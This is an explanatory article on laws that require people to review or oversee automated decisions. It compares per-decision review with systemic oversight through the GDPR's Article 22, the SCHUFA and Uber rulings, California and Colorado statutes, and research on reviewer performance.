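# Human-in-the-loop requirements for automated decisions: reviewing each decision or overseeing the system

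## Where people take part in automated decisions, and why

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal duty to involve a person in an automated decision or in the process that produces it. These duties apply to automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or their content. Benefit agencies use these systems to look for fraud, banks to score loan applicants, employers to screen candidates, and social media companies to take down posts. Lawmakers worried about mistakes and unfairness have often required that a person be involved at some point. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Vanderbilt Law Review*, 2023) cites a survey that found more than forty such government policies.

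The person's task is often much less clear. She might review each decision and change the ones she finds wrong, or she might supervise the process, testing it and correcting its faults, without seeing most of the cases. The two jobs differ in cost and in what they give the people affected by the decisions. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman asked whether Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms moderate content and handle complaints, requires a human moderator to review every decision that a user contests.

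### A post about breast cancer

In 2020, someone posted photographs on Instagram about the symptoms of breast cancer, some of which showed nudity. Software at Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, flagged the post under the rule against adult nudity and removed it, both without human involvement. The rule had an exception for breast cancer awareness, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, but the software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the image.

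The user appealed to Facebook without success. The case then went to the Oversight Board, an outside panel of experts that Facebook set up to hear selected appeals against its moderation decisions. After the Board chose the case on December 1, 2020, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the removal on January 28, 2021. In its view, the removal indicated a "lack of proper human oversight".

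Where could the human have been? There are at least seven places.

1. Writing the rule. Someone at the company decided that adult nudity comes down and that breast cancer awareness stays up.
2. Labelling the training data. People mark sample images as allowed or forbidden, and engineers fit the software to those marks. Meta has since reported that its moderators' verdicts go back into the training data as fresh labels.
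3. Setting the threshold. Software of this kind typically gives each post a score, and somebody picks the score above which a post comes down automatically. A lower threshold catches more forbidden images and also more of the permitted ones.
4. Approving the removal. A moderator could have looked at the flagged post while it was still up.
5. Deciding the complaint. After the removal, a person could have read the user's objection, looked at the image and restored it.
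6. Auditing a sample. Staff draw a random set of removals, check each against the rule and count the mistakes.
7. Stopping the system. Someone with the authority to do so switches off automatic removal, perhaps only for nudity or only in one language, until engineers have repaired it.

Approving the removal and deciding the complaint are forms of per-decision review, in which a person examines the individual case before the decision takes effect or after a complaint. The rest is systemic oversight, where people examine and correct the process that produces the decisions without looking at every case. The boundary of systemic oversight is somewhat blurred. Writing a rule before launch is ordinary design work, but it becomes oversight when someone revisits the rule because it has produced bad results. An auditor also looks at individual posts, but she does so to assess how well the software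 is working, and a user whose post is not in her sample does not benefit directly from the audit.

Suppose software removes 100,000 posts in a month, and 4,000 of those removals are wrong under the platform's own rules. Counting only removals, the error rate (the share of all decisions that are wrong) is 4 percent. Suppose users contest 3,000 removals, half of them rightly, and human reviewers restore all 1,500 posts that deserve it. The reversal rate (the share of contested decisions that reviewers overturn) is 50 percent. It is a poor guide to the error rate because users choose what to contest. Even though the reviewers made no mistakes, 2,500 wrongly removed posts stay down. An auditor who checks 1,000 removals at random would find about 40 mistakes. That would restore far fewer posts than the complaints did, but it would give an estimate of the error rate. If engineers used that estimate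 to halve the errors, the software would wrongly remove 2,000 fewer posts the next month, including posts by people who would never have complained.

The Oversight Board wrote that automated removals should be subject to both an internal audit and appeal to human review. For the audit, it recommended that Facebook continuously analyze a statistically representative sample of automated removals to reverse mistakes and learn from them. It also recommended that the company get better at detecting text laid over images. Meta reports that in February 2021 it committed to three of the recommendations and was still assessing whether three more were feasible. In an update to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), the company also said it had begun ensuring that identical content in a parallel context would stay up. This measure falls somewhere between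 reviewing each decision and overseeing the system, because it applies one person's decision about a post to copies of that post but doesn't change how the software classifies any other image.

The problem recurred. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a note on a later Board case, returns to the same recommendations on detection and auditing. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) covers fifteen more awareness posts that the company had removed from Facebook and Instagram for nudity. After the Board raised them, Meta found that it had removed them in error. These fifteen posts show that restoring one post does little to protect later ones, but they cannot show whether the error rate rose or fell in the years between, which would require the audit.

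### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and lawyers have a second set of terms for these roles. In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence described three arrangements. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop takes part in the design and monitors the system while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to override it. On Instagram, the moderator who approves a removal is in the loop, the engineer who monitors the daily number of removals and can halt them is on the loop, and the executive who decides whether software should remove nudity at all is in command.

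In the expert group's scheme, "in the loop" corresponds roughly to per-decision review, and the other two categories to systemic oversight. A complaint handler, who acts after the decision cycle is over, does not clearly fit any of the three. Crootof and colleagues count a person as in the loop if she takes part in an individual decision that an algorithm helps to make. Anyone who can change, approve or immediately implement that decision qualifies, so a complaint handler with the power to restore a post would seem to qualify too. They acknowledge that their definition includes some people whom others would place on the loop. Humans are off the loop only if nobody reviews the process, evaluates the decisions or otherwise oversees the system.

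They adopt this definition because it matches how lawmakers think, but they also call it misleading. Whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the task. If an elevator's task is to travel to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger has always been in the loop. Similarly, nobody was involved in Instagram's 2020 removal if the task was to judge one image, but many people were involved if the task was to enforce a nudity policy, since people wrote the policy, labelled images and set thresholds. A regulator who looks only at the judging of the image will try to fix problems by adding a person at that step, and may overlook the others, who had more influence over the outcome.

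Review, which looks back at an outcome, also differs from oversight, which is a continuing influence over a process. The moderator who approves a removal is reviewing, even though the post is still up, because she is judging an answer the software has already produced. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the term differently. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one operator monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight, which it considers the most consequential kind because the operator can still act before the output takes effect. In that usage, the moderator is overseeing. Because usage varies, a reader who finds "oversight" in a statute has to check whether the person can change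 an individual result or the way the system produces results.

Either job can be done without meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. Rubber-stamping is approving machine outputs without examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. These two are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. A moderator with four seconds per image may rubber-stamp removals while completely distrusting the software, and a conscientious one may study the image and caption and still defer to the flag. The result for the user is much the same. The EDPS paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes but a system in effect determines. European data protection law has to distinguish real human involvement from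 nominal involvement because it restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without involvement that the law counts as real.

People who oversee the process can lack authority too. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardize school-leaving grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

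### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that statutes requiring a human in the loop rarely say what that person is meant to accomplish, and they set out nine roles that a person might fill. They do not claim that the list is complete, and one person often fills several roles at once. They also do not sort the roles by whether each needs someone on the individual case, which determines whether a role calls for per-decision review or systemic oversight.

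The obvious role for people in automated decisions is corrective, which means making the results more accurate. One example comes from Michigan, where the unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS. It flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked and, if no answer came, began to take money out of their wages and tax refunds, all without involving anyone at the agency. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 44 percent for fraud findings in which a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

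Those figures are usually cited in favor of human review, and they do support it to a degree, although the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. But even with a reviewer, 44 percent of fraud findings were wrong, which is still a scandal. It also took an audit of many cases to discover either error rate. A claimant whose wages the agency is seizing needs someone to review her file, but the agency would have prevented more false accusations by switching MIDAS off than by adding reviewers.

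Correction has two other forms, which conflict with each other. One is situational correction, which means fitting a general answer to unusual facts. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the estimate does not apply. This correction requires a person who knows the patient. If the same gap recurs, engineers can add a question about transfusions to the program, but someone will still have to notice the next gap.

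Correcting bias may not require a person to review individual cases at all. Researchers have shown that facial recognition is less accurate for Black women than for white men, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that worries about unequal treatment may have led lawmakers in the EU and Colorado to require humans to verify matches. A verifier may catch a false match but can't detect bias from it, because an unbiased system makes false matches too. Bias is a difference in error rates between groups, so someone has to compare results across many people to find it. Reviewing individual cases might even hide the pattern by removing a few of the errors that reveal it.

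A person in a resilience role acts as the backstop when the system breaks down, like the pilot who takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive. Each flight has its own crew, so the same person oversees the system and handles the individual case. On a platform, these roles are separate. A team that can shut down a malfunctioning filter protects every user without having to read the posts first.

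People can also play a justificatory role by giving reasons for a decision. Someone who has lost a parole hearing or a job wants to know why, partly to decide whether to fight it. In the article's example, an official under French administrative law is expected to understand and explain the basis of an algorithm's recommendation. This requires insight into the particular decision but not the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues also tie legitimacy to people's being able to tell their own story and answer the story told about them. It seems hard to provide this without a person on the individual case. If the Instagram user had written "this is about cancer", a quarterly audit would not have answered the objection. Software could consider the objection and restore the post, which would satisfy some users but may not amount to a hearing.

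The dignitary role is based on the idea that letting a machine decide something important about a person is disrespectful. The article's example is criminal sentencing, where there might be reason to keep the judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. The argument does not apply to shooting down an incoming missile, because that is not a decision about a person. In the strong form of the argument, human involvement itself shows respect, so every case needs a human. In the weaker form, the human matters because she lets the person affected do things such as supply context or contest the result, so the need for her depends on whether there are other ways to provide those opportunities.

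A person may also be included so that someone is answerable for the decision. A doctor who uses software that only offers recommendations keeps the final decision and responsibility for it. That is fair if she has the power, information, judgment and time to decide for herself. If she doesn't, the literature calls her a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for things she could not have changed, or a "moral crumple zone", who also shields the system and the people who built or bought it from blame. Accountability does not obviously require a person to review each case. An executive can answer for a platform's error rate, which she can control, while many moderators lack such control over what they answer for.

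The answers are odder for the remaining roles. A stand-in, such as a reviewer who is there only to meet a requirement, shows that somebody has done something about automation. Any visible position serves that purpose, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. The friction role uses human slowness as a brake, as when a regulator requires human approval of individual trades to curb high-frequency trading. The person has to be on each decision to cause the delay, though a timer could do the same at lower cost. "Warm body" roles preserve jobs. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that a doctor stays involved, and Crootof and colleagues find this entirely predictable of a doctors' association. Per-decision review preserves jobs well because it takes so many people, but it does so for the reviewer's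 benefit rather than the patient's. Finally, someone in an interface role helps people deal with the system, like a tax adviser who enters a client's figures and explains the result. She works on the individual case but may have no influence on its outcome.

The role a law assigns to a person matters because each role requires different powers. An error corrector must be able to change the result. A person who gives reasons must be able to see how the system reached it. A liability sponge needs no particular powers. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to name the role, partly because people present one role as another. For example, a profession that wants to keep its jobs will say that it is there to catch errors. Their advice seems right, because unless the role is specified, no one can tell whether reviewing cases or overseeing the process fulfils the duty.

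### The MABA-MABA trap and the loop that isn't there

If a lawmaker wants people to correct automated decisions, it is a mistake to assume that adding a person to a machine combines their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "Men Are Better At" and what "Machines Are Better At". The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up an early one in 1951, for air traffic control. Such lists are tempting because they are accurate enough. Software is fast, consistent and never bored, and people understand context, so it seems natural to let the software flag the image and a person decide about it.

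Adding a person to an automated decision process changes the person's work. Instead of making decisions in the way that made her good at them, she watches for errors from a machine that is usually right, and people are known to be bad at sustained vigilance. Her own skill fades with disuse, and she sees only what the interface shows her. The arrangement also relies on people to catch the errors of a system installed to outperform them. It can combine the weaknesses of both, because the person slows the machine down while its speed and rigidity leave her no room to use her judgment.

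The article's starkest example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Staff were responding to a mechanical failure, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Their actions uncovered the core, and the reactor partly melted down. Poor instruments therefore contributed to what looked like human error. The article concludes that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-machine system rather than just add a person to it. American rail regulation already does something similar by requiring designers of automatic train-stopping equipment to allow for an operator's limited memory and attention, and to provide adequate warning before the operator has to act.

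This gives only limited support to systemic oversight. The operators at Three Mile Island were supervising a process rather than reviewing individual decisions, and they failed because their instruments misled them. An analyst who oversees a moderation system from a dashboard depends just as heavily on what the dashboard measures. If nobody counts wrongful removals in Portuguese, the analyst will not see them. Moving people from reviewing cases to overseeing the process changes which errors they can catch, but the information they rely on can still mislead them.

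In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further and object to the loop metaphor itself. They argue that it comes from remotely operated machines, where sensor readings travel to a controller and instructions travel back, forming a loop that can include a person. A friend who is "kept in the loop", by contrast, receives information but normally doesn't need to act on it. Decision systems, they say, have no comparable return path. Data comes in from many places and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely flows back to where the data came from. Saying that such a system has a human in the loop therefore reassures people that someone is in control without specifying what that person controls. They call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

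This is a fair complaint about language, but it is a little too strong as a description of content moderation, because reviewers' verdicts at Meta do return to the software as training labels. Wilson and colleagues accept that this kind of learning can form a true loop, but say such loops are not designed to provide oversight. That also seems correct, since a label improves the next version of the software without requiring anyone to ask whether the current version should be running. They recommend asking whether any human in the loop acts while the system is learning or while it is deciding, what effect she has, and who has measured it. In 2020 Facebook could truthfully have said that people shaped its nudity filter, even though none of them saw the post before it came down.

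## Laws that require a person in each decision

European data protection law, which governs what organizations may do with information about people, has restricted decisions made by software alone since 1995. The restriction applies to each decision separately. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant's rights depend on how the bank reached that refusal, regardless of how well the software performs on average. Newer laws in Britain and the United States also apply to individual decisions, but they differ on how much a person must do in making each one.

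### From the 1995 directive to Article 22

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected someone, and that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal qualities such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It would not have covered a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty, since the machine isn't evaluating the customer. A company could still decide by machine when entering into or performing a contract, as long as it either granted the person's request or offered safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. The article did not expressly require a human to hear that point of view. National law could also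 authorize automated decisions if it protected the person's legitimate interests.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its Article 22 drops the words about evaluating personal aspects, adds explicit consent as a third exception, and specifies a right to human intervention. A chapter comparing the two provisions, *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argues with some doubts that Article 22 protects people better on its face.

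### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

The condition about effects excludes trivial decisions. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's national data protection authorities until 2018, wrote guidelines on which effects count. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, the guidelines' examples of legal effects include effects on someone's freedom to vote, to associate with others or to take legal action, and on rights under a contract. Effects that are not legal must be important enough to deserve attention. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. It is doubtful that removing one Instagram post meets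 this standard, so the woman whose breast cancer photographs were taken down in 2020 would have had an uncertain case under Article 22.

Lawyers disagreed about what follows when all three conditions hold. The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that a company may decide by machine until somebody objects. The Working Party read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. Meyer reported in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* (2017) that this reading had surprised people because the text did not seem to support it. The difference is large in practice because most people who receive an automated refusal don't know they could object. The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in 2023, when it described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually.

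The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may decide by machine if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that the Working Party wanted "necessary" to be read narrowly. Further limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

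A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still offer safeguards, which at a minimum let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not specify. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the safeguards may include human intervention.

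A person can therefore be involved either in making each decision or only when an applicant asks. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. If a loan officer really decides each one with the help of a score, the decisions are not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides them all and the bank can show that this is necessary for the contract, the bank needs a person only for the applicants who ask for one. If 30 ask, nobody has to look at the other 970. A bank that qualifies for an exception can thus comply by having staff handle these requests, even though Article 22 is usually described as requiring a person in every important decision.

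### What counts as human involvement

Under the Working Party's guidelines, token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The Working Party published the guidelines in draft in October 2017 and finalized them the following February. In the draft, it warned that a company cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement", a position that Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, supported in its comments. The guidelines give the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, and they still count those decisions as solely automated.

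Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. For a loan, the reviewer would be an officer who understands lending, can approve an application the software would refuse, and reads the file as well as the score.

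A reviewer's authority and competence are fairly easy to check from job descriptions and training records, but actual influence on decisions is much harder to check. If a loan officer agrees with the software in 990 cases out of 1,000, she may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be right 99 percent of the time, and reading one of her files will not settle which. Under the guidelines, companies should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, as part of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. That record helps a regulator find the reviewer, but it doesn't show whether she affects the decisions.

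### SCHUFA and the clerk at the end

The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and gives the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

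If this argument were accepted, the bank might fall outside Article 22 because a person there formally made the decision. SCHUFA ran the automated process but, by its own account, made no decision. The applicant also could not have learned from the bank how the process worked, because the bank didn't know.

The Court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

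The judgment makes it much harder for lenders to defend an automated process by putting a nominal human at the end of it. A clerk may have full authority to ignore the score, but if she and her colleagues almost never do so, the decision was in effect made when the score was produced. A court therefore has to look at how lenders use scores across many loans, which is unusual for a rule about individual decisions.

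The Court did not hold that every score is a decision, and it set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If a lender weighs a score against income, savings and an interview, the score may still not count as a decision. It is also unclear how much human intervention at the scoring company would achieve, since someone at SCHUFA could correct a wrong entry or recalculate a score but could not grant the loan. The Court left it to the German court to determine whether national law validly authorized the scoring.

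### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess Uber's claim that people had made its decisions to cut drivers off from its app. Uber had cut off several drivers after its systems flagged signs of fraud. The drivers, supported by a British drivers' union, argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that members of a specialist risk team in Kraków had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this account in 2021.

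On April 4, 2023, the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that human involvement in decisions about its drivers was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the qualifications and knowledge of the employees involved, and the drivers had had no chance to speak to the people who were supposedly deciding about them. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied the same rules to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola's software generated for drivers.

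The Uber ruling is a practical test of the Working Party's criteria because it depended on proof of human involvement. The company knows what its reviewers do and the driver does not, so it seems right that a company that relies on human involvement should have to demonstrate it. Showing that it has a risk team is not enough. However, the ruling concerned particular drivers and did not examine how often the team in Kraków had been right about others.

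### Britain's rewrite and the EU's proposal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, while the original remains in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Applying that definition includes considering how far the decision was reached by profiling, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The more a profile determines the outcome, the harder it is to call the person's part meaningful, so this requirement has a similar effect to SCHUFA.

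But the Act also makes the definition matter less. UK organizations no longer need one of the three narrow exceptions to automate a decision, unless it uses sensitive data. Instead, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender can therefore openly automate all its refusals and have staff review only the cases of applicants who complain. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

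The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already described meaningful review in its guidance on AI, written under the old Article 22. Under that guidance, reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh the input data along with factors the system left out. This is close to the Working Party's test, with more emphasis on what the reviewer does.

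The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would reword Article 22 to list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, an applicant can argue that automation is never necessary for a loan, since banks lent money for centuries without it. The proposal would rule out that argument, and more loan decisions would be made automatically and reviewed by a person only if the applicant complained. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal before it takes effect.

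### California's two rules

California now has two sets of rules that depend on whether a human takes part in a decision, though it has no equivalent of the GDPR's prohibition. The California Privacy Protection Agency issued one set, its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about credit, housing or jobs, have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

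The regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement", according to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). For involvement to count, the reviewer must, before the decision, know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets this test, the rules don't apply to the decision (Manatt, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*).

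An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, including scores that a reviewer used as a primary factor. A bank officer who relied heavily on a credit score would have been using covered technology even if she also read the file. In the final version, her reading of the file can take the decision outside the rules. The draft was close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, but under the final text, coverage depends on what the reviewer is able to do and does, rather than on how much weight the score carries.

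In California, consumers can generally opt out of an automated decision when no human is involved. A business need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result, according to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*. There are also exceptions for admissions and hiring, and for assigning work and setting pay. As under Article 22, the person can be involved either before the decision or on appeal, and California largely lets the business choose which.

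The other rule comes from the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and which takes effect on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files, work product and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

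National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A person checks the file and finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer cannot discipline or fire him on the basis of the report. A person reviewing an individual case is good at correcting this kind of mistake, which arose because the timecards were accurate but did not show the leave.

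The check could be weak in other cases because the statute allows a reviewer to corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who compared the absence report only with the timecards would find that they matched. An earlier version of the bill required a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final text also doesn't specify what training the reviewer needs or give her a say in the dismissal itself. She can in effect veto the use of the output, but the employer can still fire the employee for other reasons.

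Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over its meaning. An employer that claims a productivity score was only one factor among several would escape the duty to corroborate. The act makes that claim harder to sustain, because once someone shows that the employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam court placed a similar burden on Uber. An employer that did rely primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing and state that a human corroborated the output. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is negligible for a large employer, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

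The law is narrow because a broader bill failed. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that reached well beyond dismissals, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom also wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's regulations worked. He signed the new bill before businesses had to comply with the regulations' provisions on automated decisions.

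### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's statute contains the most detailed of these definitions. The legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), imposes duties from January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

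The threshold is much lower than California's. A system is covered if its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. If the outcome is adverse, the business has thirty days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person affected can then request meaningful human review and reconsideration.

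The reviewer must have training for the task and authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, so a summary of the software's conclusions is not enough. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data used and the factors that mattered most. She must not "default to the system output". That phrase comes closer to naming automation bias than anything in Article 22, although it is hard to see how anyone could verify compliance from a single review.

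The business has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company with thousands of refusals and a small staff may argue that reviewing them all would be unreasonable. The act also excludes content moderation, so it would not have helped the Instagram user, and it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies. Depending on how the courts read it, that last exclusion might also cover a system like Michigan's MIDAS, which wrongly accused benefit claimants of fraud.

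The state attorney general may soon answer some of these questions. Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules released on August 11, 2026, contain detailed standards for meaningful human review. Ogletree Deakins (2026) says the draft reinforces the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override an adverse outcome. Independence matters because a reviewer has reasons to agree with the software if they report to the manager who bought it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a public hearing for October 26, 2026, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027.

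Colorado's older privacy rules, which date from 2023, sort automated processing into three categories: processing with no human involvement, processing that a human merely reviews, and processing in which a human meaningfully considers the data and can change the outcome. Consumers can opt out of profiling for important decisions in the first two categories, but a business may refuse the opt-out in the third. A business therefore can't refuse an opt-out by having someone rubber-stamp its decisions.

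Laws elsewhere in the country less often require a person to review each decision. Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it, and have the decision reconsidered if the data was wrong. Illinois and New York City regulate automated tools in employment mainly through notice requirements and rules against discrimination, and New York City also requires a yearly bias audit. Employers in either place can comply without having anyone reread a rejected application.

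### What the rules leave open

Under all of the rules that require human review, a company's lawyer can tell roughly whether a person's involvement counts by asking whether the reviewer has authority, knows how the system works and looks at the evidence. These criteria are very weak evidence of how well the company decides overall. Two employers could each use software to recommend dismissals and have trained reviewers with full authority and access to the files, yet the reviewers could catch nine out of ten wrongful recommendations at one employer and only one in ten at the other. Both employers may satisfy the definitions in California and Colorado, and neither has to find out how many wrongful recommendations its reviewers catch.

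The rules do address the process to some extent. The GDPR's preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimize errors, and the Working Party's guidelines recommend regular quality checks and audits of algorithms. But the preamble does not bind companies by itself, and the guidelines list those checks as good practice. California's rules go a little further. A business that relies on the hiring exception to the opt-out must use technology that works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, and nobody can establish either from one application. The same package of regulations also requires some businesses to assess risks. Laws that regulate the system itself, such as the EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive, impose firmer duties of this kind. Rules on copyright filters, airline passenger data and health insurance again call for human review.

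Colorado has moved from overseeing systems toward reviewing individual decisions. Its 2024 act would have imposed a duty of care and risk assessments on high-risk systems. The 2026 act replaces them with notices about the use of automated technology in consequential decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) and adds a right to human review. Someone who loses a job or a loan will therefore have a stronger claim to human review, but the company will have less obligation to look for the fault that affected her and everyone like her. Companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied. The act's examples of these records include version numbers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes, but not counts of how often reviewers overturned the system's decisions or should have.

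## How well people review automated decisions one by one

Laws such as Colorado's assume that a trained reviewer with authority and access to the file will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption for decades, first on pilots and plant operators and later on judges, police officers, recruiters and social workers. Most of the results are discouraging, but the exceptions suggest what a reviewer needs to catch errors.

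### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the paper is about reviewing individual decisions.

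Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that a person keep discretion. The managers of the risk tools especially favored this requirement, and answered critics by pointing out that judges and child-welfare staff could always override a score. The remaining seven, including the Working Party's guidelines, call for "meaningful" involvement, and several of them also call for the reviewer to understand how the algorithm works.

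Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight that any of these policies require. Under the letter of the law, an agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal human reviewer, although the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Green wrote, made this harder in the EU. A right to request review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it.

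Reviewers with discretion over automated decisions often use it badly, which makes it a weaker safeguard than it looks. London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions erred in the other direction, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high detention rate does not prove that a judge was wrong in any given case, but the racial gap is hard to explain as judges correcting the system's errors.

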